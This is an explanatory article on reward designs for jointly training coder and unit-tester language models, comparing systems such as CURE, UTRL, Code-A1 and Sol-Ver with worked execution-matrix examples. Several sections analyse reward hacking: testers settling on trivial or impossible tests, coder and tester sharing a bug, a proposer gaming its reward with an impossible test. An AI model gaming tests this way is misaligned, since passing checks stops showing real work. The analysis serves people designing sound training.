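# Reward designs for co-trained coder and unit-tester models

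## How a coder and a tester are trained together

Co-training a coder and a tester is a reinforcement learning method for making language models better at programming. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The coder is the model, or the role of a model, that writes candidate programs for a task. The tester writes unit tests for the same task. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, so a computer can run a program on the input and record a pass if its output matches or a failure if it doesn't.

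Programming suits reinforcement learning because running tests yields a reward without a human judge, but good tests are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks usually have only three to five tests per question, too few to tell a correct program from one that handles only common inputs. Even eight tests were too few in the paper's own example, where the task was to find every distinct triplet in a list that adds up to a target. A program passed all eight human-written tests although it returned the same triplet more than once on lists with many repeated numbers.

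A fixed set of tests also stops being useful as the coder improves, because once every program passes, flawed and sound programs earn the same reward. A tester that learns from a fixed collection of faulty programs has a similar limit, since the bugs never become subtler. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "fixed-difficulty ceiling". Co-training is meant to avoid both limits by having each model keep supplying the other with harder material.

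A good tester is also useful after training. In best-of-N selection, a coder samples N programs for a task and the system keeps the one that passes the most generated tests.

### One training step

CURE, the system described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), follows the basic procedure closely. For each task, the model samples 16 programs and then 16 unit tests. Sampling is random, so the programs differ, and usually some are right and some wrong. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in an execution matrix, a table of passes and failures with one row per program and one column per test. CURE also includes columns for ground-truth tests, trusted tests supplied with the training task.

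Each row of this table shows which tests one program passed, and the coder's reward for that program is computed from the row. In CURE, the reward is the number of ground-truth tests the program passed. Each column shows which programs passed one test, and the tester's reward for that test is computed from the column. The model is then updated twice, once using the programs and their rewards and once using the tests and theirs. The next step starts from the updated model.

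The update rule is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as a variant of an older algorithm that needs a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

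*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

and this one number weights the update for every token (word fragment) of the answer. Four programs with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 1, or all four earn 0, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing.

The coder gets no signal from tests that every program passes or every program fails, because they reward all the programs equally. Code-A1 uses this property when the machine that runs the code stops responding, giving all the affected samples zero reward so that the fault doesn't push the model in any direction. It also updates the tester using only the groups of test suites whose rewards vary most.

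### Validity and strictness

A test's value depends on its validity and its strictness. A test is valid if its expected output is right, so that every correct program passes it. The strictness of a valid test is the share of incorrect programs it rejects. A valid test is trivial if nearly all incorrect programs pass it too.

One example task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers. There are three tests and four candidate programs, of which only program A is correct.

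| Program | [5, 5, 3] → 5 | [1, 2, 3] → 2 | [5, 5, 3] → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second from the top | fail | pass | pass |
| B: sorts, takes the second from the top | pass | pass | fail |
| C: skips repeats, tracks the largest and second-largest values, both starting at 0 | fail | pass | pass |
| D: removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second from the bottom | pass | pass | fail |

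The left-hand test is wrong because the correct answer for [5, 5, 3] is 3. It rejects the correct program and passes two faulty ones. The middle test is valid but trivial. All three faulty programs pass it, so its strictness is zero. The right-hand test is valid and rejects two of the three faulty programs, so its strictness is two thirds. Program C still passes, and only a test that uses a list of negative numbers would reject it.

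Best-of-N selection cannot distinguish A from the other programs on this matrix because each program passes exactly two of the three tests. Without the wrong test, A and C would lead with two passes each, while B and D would have one each.

The wrong test and the strict one use the same input. Its repeated 5 can make a careless program fail, and it can lead the tester to predict the wrong output in the same way. Sources disagree on how hard that prediction is. Wang and colleagues, in the CURE work, argue that writing a good test is much easier than solving the task, because finding the output for one input doesn't require a general algorithm. Li and colleagues think it takes reasoning comparable to writing the program. The CURE measurements partly support both views. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote correct tests 72.8% of the time and correct programs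 76.3% of the time on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. On CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems, it wrote correct tests 20.7% of the time and correct programs 7.3% of the time, so tests were easier to get right than programs, but about four in five tests were still wrong.

A tester can improve in one quality while getting worse in another, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained versions of the same tester under different rewards and tried them on 911 pairs of a task and a faulty program. One reward gave separate credit for correct outputs and for inputs that would expose the bug if paired with the right output. Under it, 62.56% of inputs could expose the bug, but only 44.67% of tests were valid, meaning they had the right output. Another reward gave credit only for tests that were valid and caught the bug. Under that reward, fewer inputs could expose the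 bug (47.53%), but more tests were valid (67.72%). The share of all tests that were valid and caught the bug was nearly the same under the first reward (30.07%) and the second (29.74%), so that figure alone doesn't distinguish the two testers. The first tester's valid tests were stricter, with about 67% of them catching the bug, compared with about 44% of the second's.

A larger test suite is also more likely to contain an invalid test. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* that one invalid test can make an otherwise useful suite reject a correct program. If each test independently had a 90% chance of being valid, all the tests in a suite of ten would be valid only about 35% of the time.

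A common measure of strictness is the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately faulty copies of a correct program that a test suite catches. A faulty copy might, for instance, change a "less than" into a "less than or equal to". Because only valid tests count towards the score, a tester can score highly with a few elaborate tests while most of its output is invalid. Code-A1's evaluation therefore multiplies the mutation score by the share of valid tests. The product is harder to inflate, but it doesn't show which factor changed. Mutation scores also depend on the kinds of alteration chosen, and Liang and colleagues report evidence that they are a weaker guide to how well tests find bugs already present in a program.

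### Where the designs differ

Designs differ in whether one model plays both roles or two models train side by side, and in what the tester sees. A black-box tester sees only the task description, while a white-box tester also sees the candidate program and can target its weaknesses. Black-box tests apply equally to every program, so the execution matrix is complete. White-box tests are written for a specific program, and in Code-A1 each program is run on the tests written for it, plus stored tests that earlier programs failed. Wang and colleagues use two models in Code-A1 because, they argue, a single model with white-box access will write trivial tests to collect easy rewards as a coder.

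The next choice is how to reward each model. The tester can be rewarded for agreeing with the code, for making the code fail, or for separating correct programs from incorrect ones, and these rewards lead to different stable outcomes. The coder's reward matters as much, because if it is based on generated tests, it directly inherits their defects. CURE instead rewards the coder on ground-truth tests, so the coder cannot raise its reward by passing weak generated ones.

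Training also relies on trusted material. Ground-truth tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones. A reference solution, meaning a trusted correct program, separates valid tests from invalid ones. The system runs the solution on the test's input and compares the result with the test's predicted output. Wang and colleagues present CURE's requirement as light because it needs no ground-truth code, which they describe as costly to collect. Lee and colleagues make a similar case for UTRL, saying that it needs no ground-truth tests and that pairs of tasks and solutions are available at large scale. Liang and colleagues point out that CURE still depends on reference supervision even without a reference program, and they also note that UTRL depends on reference programs.

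| System | Models | Tester sees | Tester earns for | Coder earns for | Trusted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, Wang and colleagues | one, both roles | task | tests that correct programs pass and incorrect ones fail | passing ground-truth tests | ground-truth tests |
| UTRL, Lee and colleagues | two | task | valid tests, and programs caught by them | passing valid generated tests | reference solution |
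| Code-A1, Wang and colleagues | two | task and program | valid tests, and failures of the coder | passing generated tests and stored earlier ones | reference solution |
| ATGen, Li and colleagues | trained tester, fixed outside coder | task and program | correct outputs, and breaking the program | no training | reference solution and ground-truth tests |

Two other systems fit this pattern only loosely. *CoSPlay* (2026) uses the execution matrix to refine a pool of programs and a pool of tests while answering a question. It uses no trusted material and doesn't change the model's weights. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one role plants bugs in correct programs and the other repairs them. Unit tests check the work, and a small reference set of bugs helps keep the planted bugs realistic.

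### Reading the curves

When a coder trains against fixed tests, a rising pass rate means that it passes more of the same tests. When a tester is trained alongside it, the tests change too, so the pass rate alone doesn't show whether either model has improved. Suppose that all tests are valid, 40% of the coder's programs are wrong, and the tests catch half of those, which gives a pass rate of 80%. The rate stays at 80% if the coder improves until 25% of its programs are wrong and the tests improve until they catch four fifths of those. It also stays at 80% if the coder gets worse, so that 60% of its programs are wrong, and the tests catch only a third of them.

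A tester's reward can fall even as the tester improves. In UTRL, the tester's main reward is the share of the coder's programs that its valid tests catch. Lee and colleagues trained the tester until this reward levelled off, then trained the coder, then returned to the tester. By then the reward had dropped from 0.63 to 0.37, because the updated coder's mistakes were harder to catch, and more training raised it only to about 0.45. Yet when the two testers were used to choose among programs in best-of-N selection, the second-round tester's choices were correct about 0.9 percentage points more often, averaged over four coding models. The gain is small, but unlike the change in reward, it is a valid comparison between rounds because both testers' choices were checked against the same ground-truth tests.

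Code-A1 (Wang et al.) reports the opposite error. When the tester was rewarded only for writing valid tests, the coder's reward rose on trivial tests.

Strictness therefore has to be measured on the same faulty programs before and after training. Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the tester, giving it new tasks, and reporting how often its test suites reject programs known to be correct and how often they reject programs known to be faulty. The first rate identifies testers that look strict because their expected outputs are wrong. The source of the faulty programs also matters. The ATGen evaluation always uses the same 911 programs, so its testers can be compared with one another. But those programs come from GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the faulty programs during training, so the evaluation shows only how well a tester catches that model's mistakes.

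## Three ways to pay the tester, worked on one example

A shared reward pays coder and tester together when programs pass a test, a zero-sum reward pays the tester when they fail, and a discrimination reward pays it for separating correct programs from incorrect ones. A small execution matrix shows how differently these rewards rank the same tests. The task is again to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers, now with two correct programs and two incorrect ones:

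- Program A removes duplicates, sorts, and takes the second value from the top. It is correct.
- Program B skips repeats and tracks the largest and second-largest values, both starting at minus infinity. It is also correct.
- Program C sorts and takes the second value from the top without removing duplicates, so it fails on lists whose largest value repeats.
- Program D tracks the two largest values without skipping repeats, and starts both at 0, so it fails on repeats and on negative numbers.

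The tester writes five tests. In the simplest version of each design, a test's shared reward is the fraction of the four programs that pass it, and its zero-sum reward is one minus that fraction. Its discrimination reward is the number of incorrect programs it rejects if A and B both pass, and zero otherwise.

| Test | Programs that pass | Shared | Zero-sum | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
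| 1: [5, 5, 3] → 3 (valid, strict) | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2: [1, 2, 3] → 2 (valid, trivial) | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: [4, 9, 7] → 4 (wrong, matches no program) | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4: [5, 5, 3] → 5 (wrong, matches the bug) | C, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5: [−1, −2, −3] → −2 (valid, less strict) | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The example is invented. Its stable outcomes are calculated from the reward formulas, so they are predictions about training, not experimental findings.

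The shared reward is highest for the trivial Test 2, the zero-sum reward for the impossible Test 3, and the discrimination reward for Test 1. The shared and zero-sum rewards also give Test 1 and Test 4 the same amount, although Test 1 is the most useful test in the table and Test 4 is the most misleading. This is because two programs pass each of these tests, and both rewards depend only on how many programs pass, not which ones.

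Under the shared reward, the group's average is 0.55, so GRPO gives Test 2 an advantage of +1.36 and Test 1 an advantage of −0.15. A single update therefore makes Test 1, the strict test, slightly less likely. Under the zero-sum reward, every advantage changes sign because the two rewards always add up to one, and Test 3 has the highest advantage, at +1.66. Under the discrimination reward, the advantages are +1.75 for Test 1, +0.5 for Test 5, and −0.75 for each of the other three. This basic version gives the same reward to a harmless trivial test and a misleading wrong one, whereas CURE's fuller formula gives Test 4 a negative reward.

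### How the ranking changes as the coder improves

The pattern doesn't depend on these particular programs. Let *p* be the share of sampled programs that are correct, and *b* the share of incorrect programs that pass a given test. Suppose that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, as Wang and colleagues also assume in their analysis of CURE. Then the pass rates are

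valid test: *p* + (1 − *p*)*b*

invalid test: (1 − *p*)*b*

A valid test's pass rate is at least *p* and an invalid test's is at most 1 − *p*, so once more than half of the programs are correct, every valid test has a higher pass rate than every invalid one. The shared reward then favours valid tests, but among them it still favours the least strict. The zero-sum reward reverses this ranking, placing every invalid test above every valid one. A better coder makes this worse because fewer of its programs fail valid tests.

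When fewer than half of the programs are correct, the shared reward can be higher for a wrong test than for a strict, valid one. If three programs in four share a bug, a wrong test that expects the buggy output earns 0.75, while a valid test that catches the bug earns 0.25.

The assumption fails for tasks with several acceptable outputs. Liang and colleagues give the example of sorting objects with equal keys, where a test that expects one particular order may reject a correct program. Such a test accepts some correct programs and rejects others, and its basic discrimination reward is zero if any correct program in the sample fails it.

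### Where training can settle

A degenerate equilibrium is an outcome in which neither role gains by changing its behavior, yet the tests no longer distinguish good code from bad. To find these outcomes, we have to consider how the coder responds to the tests. Suppose first that the coder's reward is the share of generated tests that its program passes.

**Shared reward.** If every test is like Test 2, all four programs and the tester earn the maximum reward of 1. All the advantages are then zero, so training stops, regardless of how much of the coder's code is still wrong. Correct programs with strict, valid tests would also earn 1 for both roles, but trivial tests are an easier way to get there because they don't require the coder to solve the task or the tester to predict outputs for difficult inputs.

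Code and tests that contain the same mistake form another equilibrium. If the coder writes only programs like C and the tester writes only tests like Test 4, every program passes and both roles again earn 1. This outcome is harder to escape than trivial testing. A coder that happens to write a correct program loses nothing under trivial tests but earns 0 under Test 4. A tester that tries Test 1 on a sample of programs like C also earns 0. To escape, both roles would have to change together, but the update rule scores each answer against the other role's current behavior.

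The coder and tester can make the same mistake without deliberately coordinating. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that two roles built from the same pretrained model are equally prone to error, so their agreement is unreliable as verification. A white-box tester can copy a mistake even more directly, by working out what the program returns and writing that down as the expected output. Liang and colleagues describe this for a function that must sort a list without modifying the original. If the program sorts in place, a test copied from it can accept the modification it should catch.

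In a simpler version, the tests are individually valid but all expect the same value. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, noticed that a function that always returns True can pass such a suite. Their system, Sol-Ver, selects tests with varied outputs to prevent this, but a suite with varied outputs can still be trivial if its inputs are easy.

**Zero-sum reward.** Without a check on validity, the tester gets the most reward from wrong tests. But if the coder is rewarded for passing generated tests, it can learn to match any predictable error. Test 3's expected output, for example, is the smallest value in the list. If the tester always made that error, the coder could get full reward by returning the smallest value, and the tester would have to find a new error. The two models reach a stable point only when the wrong outputs are unpredictable. Every program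 then gets about zero reward, so the coder has no signal to learn from.

Suppose instead that the system runs a reference solution on each input and gives no reward to a test whose expected output is wrong. A valid test now earns (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), the share of all programs that it correctly rejects. Stricter tests earn more as long as some programs are incorrect. When *p* reaches 1, every valid test earns zero, however strict it is. Correct code with trivial tests is therefore stable, although the tests would be useless for judging a weaker coder.

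This outcome can correct itself, unlike the outcome under the shared reward. If the coder drifts towards programs like C, Test 1 starts to receive a reward again. But an update can reinforce such a test only if the tester still writes one occasionally. If the tester has stopped producing lists with repeated values, C can persist alongside trivial tests even though another test would receive a higher reward.

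A designer can also make validity a bonus instead of a condition. Code-A1 combines such a bonus with a reward for failures, and warns that giving validity too much weight encourages trivial tests, while giving it too little risks invalid ones.

**Discrimination reward.** Dividing the discrimination column of the table by four gives 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which are the zero-sum rewards with the invalid tests set to zero. In its basic form, then, the discrimination reward is a zero-sum reward with a validity condition, and it also vanishes when all the programs are correct. It infers a test's validity from sampled programs already presumed correct, instead of checking the expected output directly with a reference solution.

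That inference fails when the sample contains no correct program. If only C and D remain, every test satisfies the condition because no correct program is left to fail it. Tests 1 and 3 then both earn 2, although Test 3 is wrong. Giving zero reward in these cases avoids the error but removes all guidance on the hardest tasks. Such cases are common with a weak coder. CURE's 14-billion-parameter model had a 7.3% success rate on CodeForces before training. At that rate, 16 attempts would all fail about 30% of the time if every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent. The real share would be higher because some problems are much harder than others.

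The system can also count an incorrect program as correct. Suppose the trusted tests include negative numbers but no repeated values. Program C then passes them all and is treated as correct. Test 1 receives no reward because it rejects C, and Test 5, which catches only D, receives the highest reward. The reward therefore penalises the tester for writing a test stricter than the trusted ones.

Labels based on agreement alone could make the rewards completely wrong. If C and D were labelled correct, Test 4 would earn 2 and Test 1 would earn nothing. The formula favours whichever programs are labelled correct, even if the label is wrong, so protection against this error comes from the trusted material used to assign the labels.

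### The tester's pay and the coder's pay

The tester's reward only affects which tests appear in later steps, so even a good one doesn't protect the coder from bad tests in the current step. On the five tests in the example, programs A, B and C each pass three, and D passes two. GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage, +0.58, so it reinforces C, which is incorrect, as strongly as A and B, which are correct. This happens whether the tester earned a shared, zero-sum or discrimination reward for writing the tests.

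If the two wrong tests are removed, A and B pass all three remaining tests, C passes two and D passes one. C's advantage falls to −0.30, while A and B get +0.90. A validity check on the tests can therefore protect the coder from wrong tests even if its reward still comes from generated tests. UTRL and Code-A1 use such a check, while CURE keeps generated tests out of the coder's reward.

The combinations lead to different stable outcomes, again derived from the formulas:

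| Tester's reward | Coder earns on generated tests | Coder earns on trusted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Trivial tests with any code, or code and tests with the same bug | Trivial tests, with code as good as the trusted tests require |
| Zero-sum, no validity check | Unpredictable wrong tests, and a coder that learns nothing | Wrong tests, but a coder that still learns |
| Zero-sum, with validity check | Correct code, after which tests may become trivial | The same, but trusted tests still catch some new bugs |
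| Discrimination, using trusted labels | Correct code, after which tests may become trivial or wrong and mislead the coder | The same drift in the tests, without directly misleading the coder |

Under the shared reward, trusted tests break up the pairing of C with Test 4 if they include a list with repeated values, because program C then loses reward whatever the tester writes. The coder improves, and once most programs are correct, wrong tests earn less than valid ones. Trivial tests still earn more than strict ones. At *p* = 0.9, a perfectly strict test earns 0.9 and a trivial one earns 1. GRPO magnifies this small gap because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If half the tests in a group earned 0.9 and half earned 1, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. Training keeps favouring trivial tests until no incorrect programs remain.

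The same arithmetic helps a tester with a validity check and a zero-sum reward. Even when only one program in ten is faulty, a test that catches the faulty program can receive a strong advantage over one that misses it.

With the reward in the discrimination row, tests can become invalid as well as less strict. When all the programs are correct, valid and invalid tests both earn zero, so the tester has no incentive to keep its expected outputs correct. Training on wrong tests can then push the coder away from correct programs. Once some programs are incorrect, the tester can earn reward again, so the likely result is a cycle rather than a permanent collapse.

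Trusted tests prevent bad generated tests from misleading the coder directly, but the tester can still affect the code in two indirect ways. If one model plays both roles, every tester update also changes the weights that write the code. And if the system uses generated tests for best-of-N selection after training, weak tests can lead it to pick a faulty program.

Rewarding the coder only on trusted tests protects it from invalid tests, but the coder then gains nothing directly when the tester finds bugs that the trusted tests miss. Rewarding the coder on generated tests lets it benefit from those discoveries, but requires a reliable way to remove invalid tests.

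### Paying for intermediate difficulty

A different reward tries to avoid both trivial and impossible tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model to propose programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle hides part of a program, its input or its output, and the model has to recover the missing part. If *s* is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, the proposer earns

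*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

If we treat each unit test as a puzzle and its pass rate as *s*, the five tests get rewards of 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.25. The impossible Test 3 no longer gets the highest reward, and the trivial Test 2 still gets nothing. But Test 4 gets the same reward as Test 1, because the formula, like the simpler rewards, depends only on the number of passes.

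Some invalid tests earn even more. On [−1, −2, −3], program D returns 0. A test that expects 0 passes only D and earns 0.75, while no valid test can earn more than 0.5 with A and B in the sample. In general, a valid test earns at most 1 − *p*, and an invalid test that at least one program passes earns at least *p*. So with a good coder, the test with the highest reward is one that expects the output of a rare bug. When every program is correct, all tests earn zero, so this reward also gives the tester no guidance at the end of training.

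Absolute Zero avoids wrong outputs by having a Python interpreter compute them from a program and an input that the proposer supplies. A tester has only a task description, or a description and a program that may be faulty, so running code can't reliably produce the correct output unless the system also has a reference solution.

The formula's reward rises as success becomes rarer, then drops to zero when no attempt succeeds, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty most. If a puzzle's true success rate is *q* and the solver makes *n* independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This peaks at a success rate of about 37% with four attempts and about 17% with sixteen, so under the same formula, more attempts steer the proposer towards harder puzzles.

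Self-Questioning Language Models applies a similar idea to unit tests. The proposer writes a problem with five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of those tests that its program passes. The proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some tests but not all, and 0 otherwise. Training uses no trusted tests or solutions.

This rule can reward a wrong test directly. If all five tests are valid and the program is correct, the program passes all of them and the proposer gets no reward. If the proposer replaces one valid test with an impossible one, the program passes four and the proposer gets a reward of 1. The proposer could get full reward from almost any working program by writing four trivial tests and one impossible test.

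Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that a 3-billion-parameter coding model's accuracy on 123 Codeforces problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. The figure averages the best score from each of three runs of 100 training steps, so it wouldn't reveal a later decline. It also measures only the solver's accuracy, not whether the tests were valid. The evidence that training the proposer helped is mixed. The solver reached 34.3% with a proposer that never changed, 39.1% when the proposer was updated every five steps, and 32.4% when it was updated every ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs outside guidance to correct a wrong answer that the model gives repeatedly.

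*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores a bug's validity separately from its difficulty. A model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. A planted bug earns −1 if it fails a series of consistency checks. One of these checks is that tests which passed on the original code fail after the change. A valid bug earns −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeds or none does. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so it earns 0.55 when a quarter succeed and 0.1 when half do. The original software acts as the trusted reference, so an invalid bug cannot earn reward by being hard to repair.

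Even valid tasks of suitable difficulty can be poor training material. With a plain prompt, the bugs in Wei and colleagues' system became superficial one-line changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* rewards bugs whose repair rate falls within a middle band, but without further guidance its bug writer increasingly wrote difficult, unrealistic bugs. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with one for puzzles whose effect on the model's weights resembles that of training on trusted solutions to 32 mathematics problems. This ties the reward more closely to useful learning, but it also requires trusted solutions, which the loop had previously not needed.

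### Enforcing validity outside the reward

If the results depend so heavily on a validity check, the choice of reward may matter less than it seems. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this with a model that proposes Python programs and predicts what they print. The proposer earned one minus the solver's accuracy, with no exception for impossible tasks, so its reward was close to the zero-sum design. The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same question. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice.

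In all three runs with the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver earned reward only for agreement. Accuracy fell below 1% in all four runs without the gate.

The failures resemble the outcomes derived from the reward rules. When the solver's reward depended on the true output, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output varied between runs, for example through Python's hash randomisation. Those programs had no stable answer, much like a test that no program can pass. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its answers agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps but were almost never correct.

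The experiment also shows why one role's reward cannot fix a flaw in the other's. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to true outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner tasks, on which the solver could reach agreement more easily.

They conclude that the gate, not the reward, is what limits stability. Their second set of experiments supports a narrower claim. It used a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output, so ambiguous programs could not occur. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, at 50% and 58%, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. In this setting, the solver's reward did decide whether training collapsed.

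A coder and tester would also need a stronger gate. The gate in these experiments checks that a program has a definite output, but a tester can pair an input that passes this check with the wrong expected output. Tests 3 and 4 both do this, and only a comparison with a trusted output would exclude them.

When Pu and colleagues let through just 5% of the tasks that failed the gate, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training widened from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions of the same kind collapsed only when they let through 40%. A reference solution with an undetected bug would create a similar leak, and the coder's reward could become misleading well before a benchmark score fell.

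## Sol-Ver and CoSPlay: keeping code and tests that agree

Without trusted tests or a reference solution, the main evidence that a program or a test is correct is that they agree. Sol-Ver uses this agreement to choose training data, and CoSPlay uses it to choose an answer without changing the model's weights. Neither system gives the tester a numerical reward, but both keep tests that programs pass. This selection favors trivial tests, as well as code and tests that share a mistake, just as the shared reward does.

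### How Sol-Ver selects its training data

Lin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and had it invent 103,280 programming problems inspired by snippets of open-source code. For each problem, the model writes several programs and a set of tests. It writes each test's input first, then predicts the expected output several times, and the system takes the most common answer.

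Sol-Ver treats a program and a problem's tests as correct if the program passes all of the tests. In each round, supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to imitate these programs and tests, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The coder's rejected answers are programs that failed the tests, and the tester's are other outputs the model predicted for the same input. Lin and colleagues ran three rounds, and for the third they kept only programs that passed the tests written by both earlier versions of the model.

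These preference pairs teach the tester which output to expect, but not which inputs expose bugs, because the preferred and rejected tests always share an input. Fine-tuning does teach inputs, but only from tests that some program passed. In the first round, only 45% of problems produced a program and test set that agreed. Hard inputs make agreement less likely, since programs fail on them more often and the model mispredicts their outputs more often. The tests kept for fine-tuning therefore probably over-represent easy inputs, although Lin and colleagues didn't measure this.

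Loosening the agreement rule made the coder worse. When the preferred program had to pass only some of the tests, the number of preference pairs rose from 12,525 to 25,525. But accuracy on MBPP, the set of basic Python problems, fell to 36.0%, below the untrained model's 38.6%. Requiring a pass rate above 75% worked about as well as requiring full agreement.

Sol-Ver has two filters against weak tests. One selects tests with varied outputs, and the other selects tests that together run as many of the program's branches as possible, such as both sides of an "if" statement. But branch coverage can't reveal a case that the program leaves out. In the second-largest-value task, Program C, which doesn't remove duplicates, has no branches, so the trivial input [1, 2, 3] covers all of it. Lin and colleagues don't report training without either filter, so the filters' effect on strictness is unknown.

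The formal description of Sol-Ver gives the tester access to the program, but the published prompts for writing test inputs and outputs contain only the task. Leaving out the program makes it harder for the tester to copy the program's mistakes. The two roles can still misread the task in the same way because one model plays both.

### What changed over Sol-Ver's rounds

Lin and colleagues measured three quantities on MBPP and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. All figures are percentages.

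| Measure | Untrained | Round 1, fine-tuning | Round 1, DPO | Round 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: correct programs | 38.60 | 38.60 | 40.80 | 41.00 |
| MBPP: correct test outputs | 42.68 | 49.01 | 49.50 | 51.76 |
| MBPP: flawed programs accepted | 12.75 | 12.57 | 10.32 | 9.60 |
| LiveCodeBench: correct programs | 18.23 | 24.86 | 25.97 | 27.24 |
| LiveCodeBench: correct test outputs | 20.14 | 36.43 | 37.09 | 41.50 |
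| LiveCodeBench: flawed programs accepted | 20.76 | 20.65 | 19.34 | 18.63 |

The paper reports a headline average improvement of 17.49% in test generation. This figure matches the average relative decrease in flawed programs accepted, not the increase in correct outputs, which was much larger on LiveCodeBench.

The tester became more accurate, but the output measure uses inputs from the benchmarks, so it can't show whether the tester's own inputs became trivial.

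The acceptance rate for flawed programs is more informative. Lin and colleagues collected 400 faulty programs for each benchmark from the untrained model and used them to evaluate every round. If the tests had become trivial, more of these programs should have passed, but fewer did. This is the best evidence that Sol-Ver's tests didn't collapse, though it isn't conclusive because the paper doesn't specify whether the tests used the benchmarks' inputs or the tester's own. With the benchmarks' inputs, better output prediction alone would lower the rate, since every faulty program fails at least one of the benchmark's tests.

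In the first round, fine-tuning on tests that agreed with code raised the tester's output accuracy by 6 points on MBPP and 16 points on LiveCodeBench, but lowered its acceptance of flawed programs by less than 0.2 points on each. DPO, which came next and also used rejected examples, barely changed output accuracy but lowered acceptance of flawed programs by 2.3 points on MBPP and 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench.

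The share of generated programs that passed generated tests also rose with each round. Lin and colleagues attribute this to more accurate expected outputs, and their examples fit that explanation. For a function that converts 3,781 seconds into whole minutes, the expected output changed from 3 to 61 and then to the correct 63. But the pass rate would also rise if the tests became easier or if the code and tests contained the same mistakes.

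A more direct check is to use the model's tests to choose among programs. Before training, this lowered MBPP accuracy to 35.0%, from 38.6% without selection. Lin and colleagues don't report the same check after training.

### CoSPlay's four steps

CoSPlay first has the model list possible solution plans and how each could fail. The model then writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Half of the test inputs target the listed failures and half are random valid inputs. For each input, the model predicts the output four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree.

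The system builds an execution matrix from these programs and tests, then repeats four steps up to five times, updating the matrix after each one:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test. If each test had an independent 50% chance of being valid, a correct program would fail all 16 only about once in 65,000 cases.
2. It refreshes the test with the fewest passes above zero. The model sees the old test and a program that passes it, and writes a replacement meant to break their agreement.
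3. It finds the test with the most passes short of all 16 and asks the model to repair each program that fails it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or no program passes, since neither kind separates the programs.

In Step 1, CoSPlay keeps tests that no program passes, because such a test may be valid and expose a bug that all 16 programs share. If still no program passes the test after the repairs in Step 3, Step 4 replaces it as probably wrong. CoSPlay can therefore discard a valid test if the repairs don't fix the shared bug.

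The cycle also ends early if every program passes every test, even if the programs are faulty and the tests trivial.

### When a pass count indicates correctness

These steps assume that programs and tests with more passes are more likely to be correct. *CoSPlay* derives a condition for this. Let *v* be the share of tests that are valid. An incorrect program passes a valid test with probability *b*₁ and an invalid one with probability *b*₂. If a correct program passes all valid tests and no invalid ones, correct programs pass more tests on average when

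*v* > *b*₂ / (1 − *b*₁ + *b*₂).

If incorrect programs pass 60% of valid tests and 10% of invalid ones, more than 20% of the tests must be valid for pass counts to favor correct programs on average. Trivial tests or shared mistakes alone can raise this threshold, making pass counts less reliable. It rises to 50% if the valid tests are so easy that incorrect programs pass 90% of them, or if shared mistakes let incorrect programs pass 40% of the invalid ones.

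The best-of-N results are consistent with such a threshold. Only 12.5% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote directly were valid, and increasing the number of programs and tests from 16 to 256 lowered its best-of-N accuracy from 26.5% to 22.5%, with some fluctuation in between. About a third of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests were valid, and the same increase raised its accuracy from 36.8% to 40.3%.

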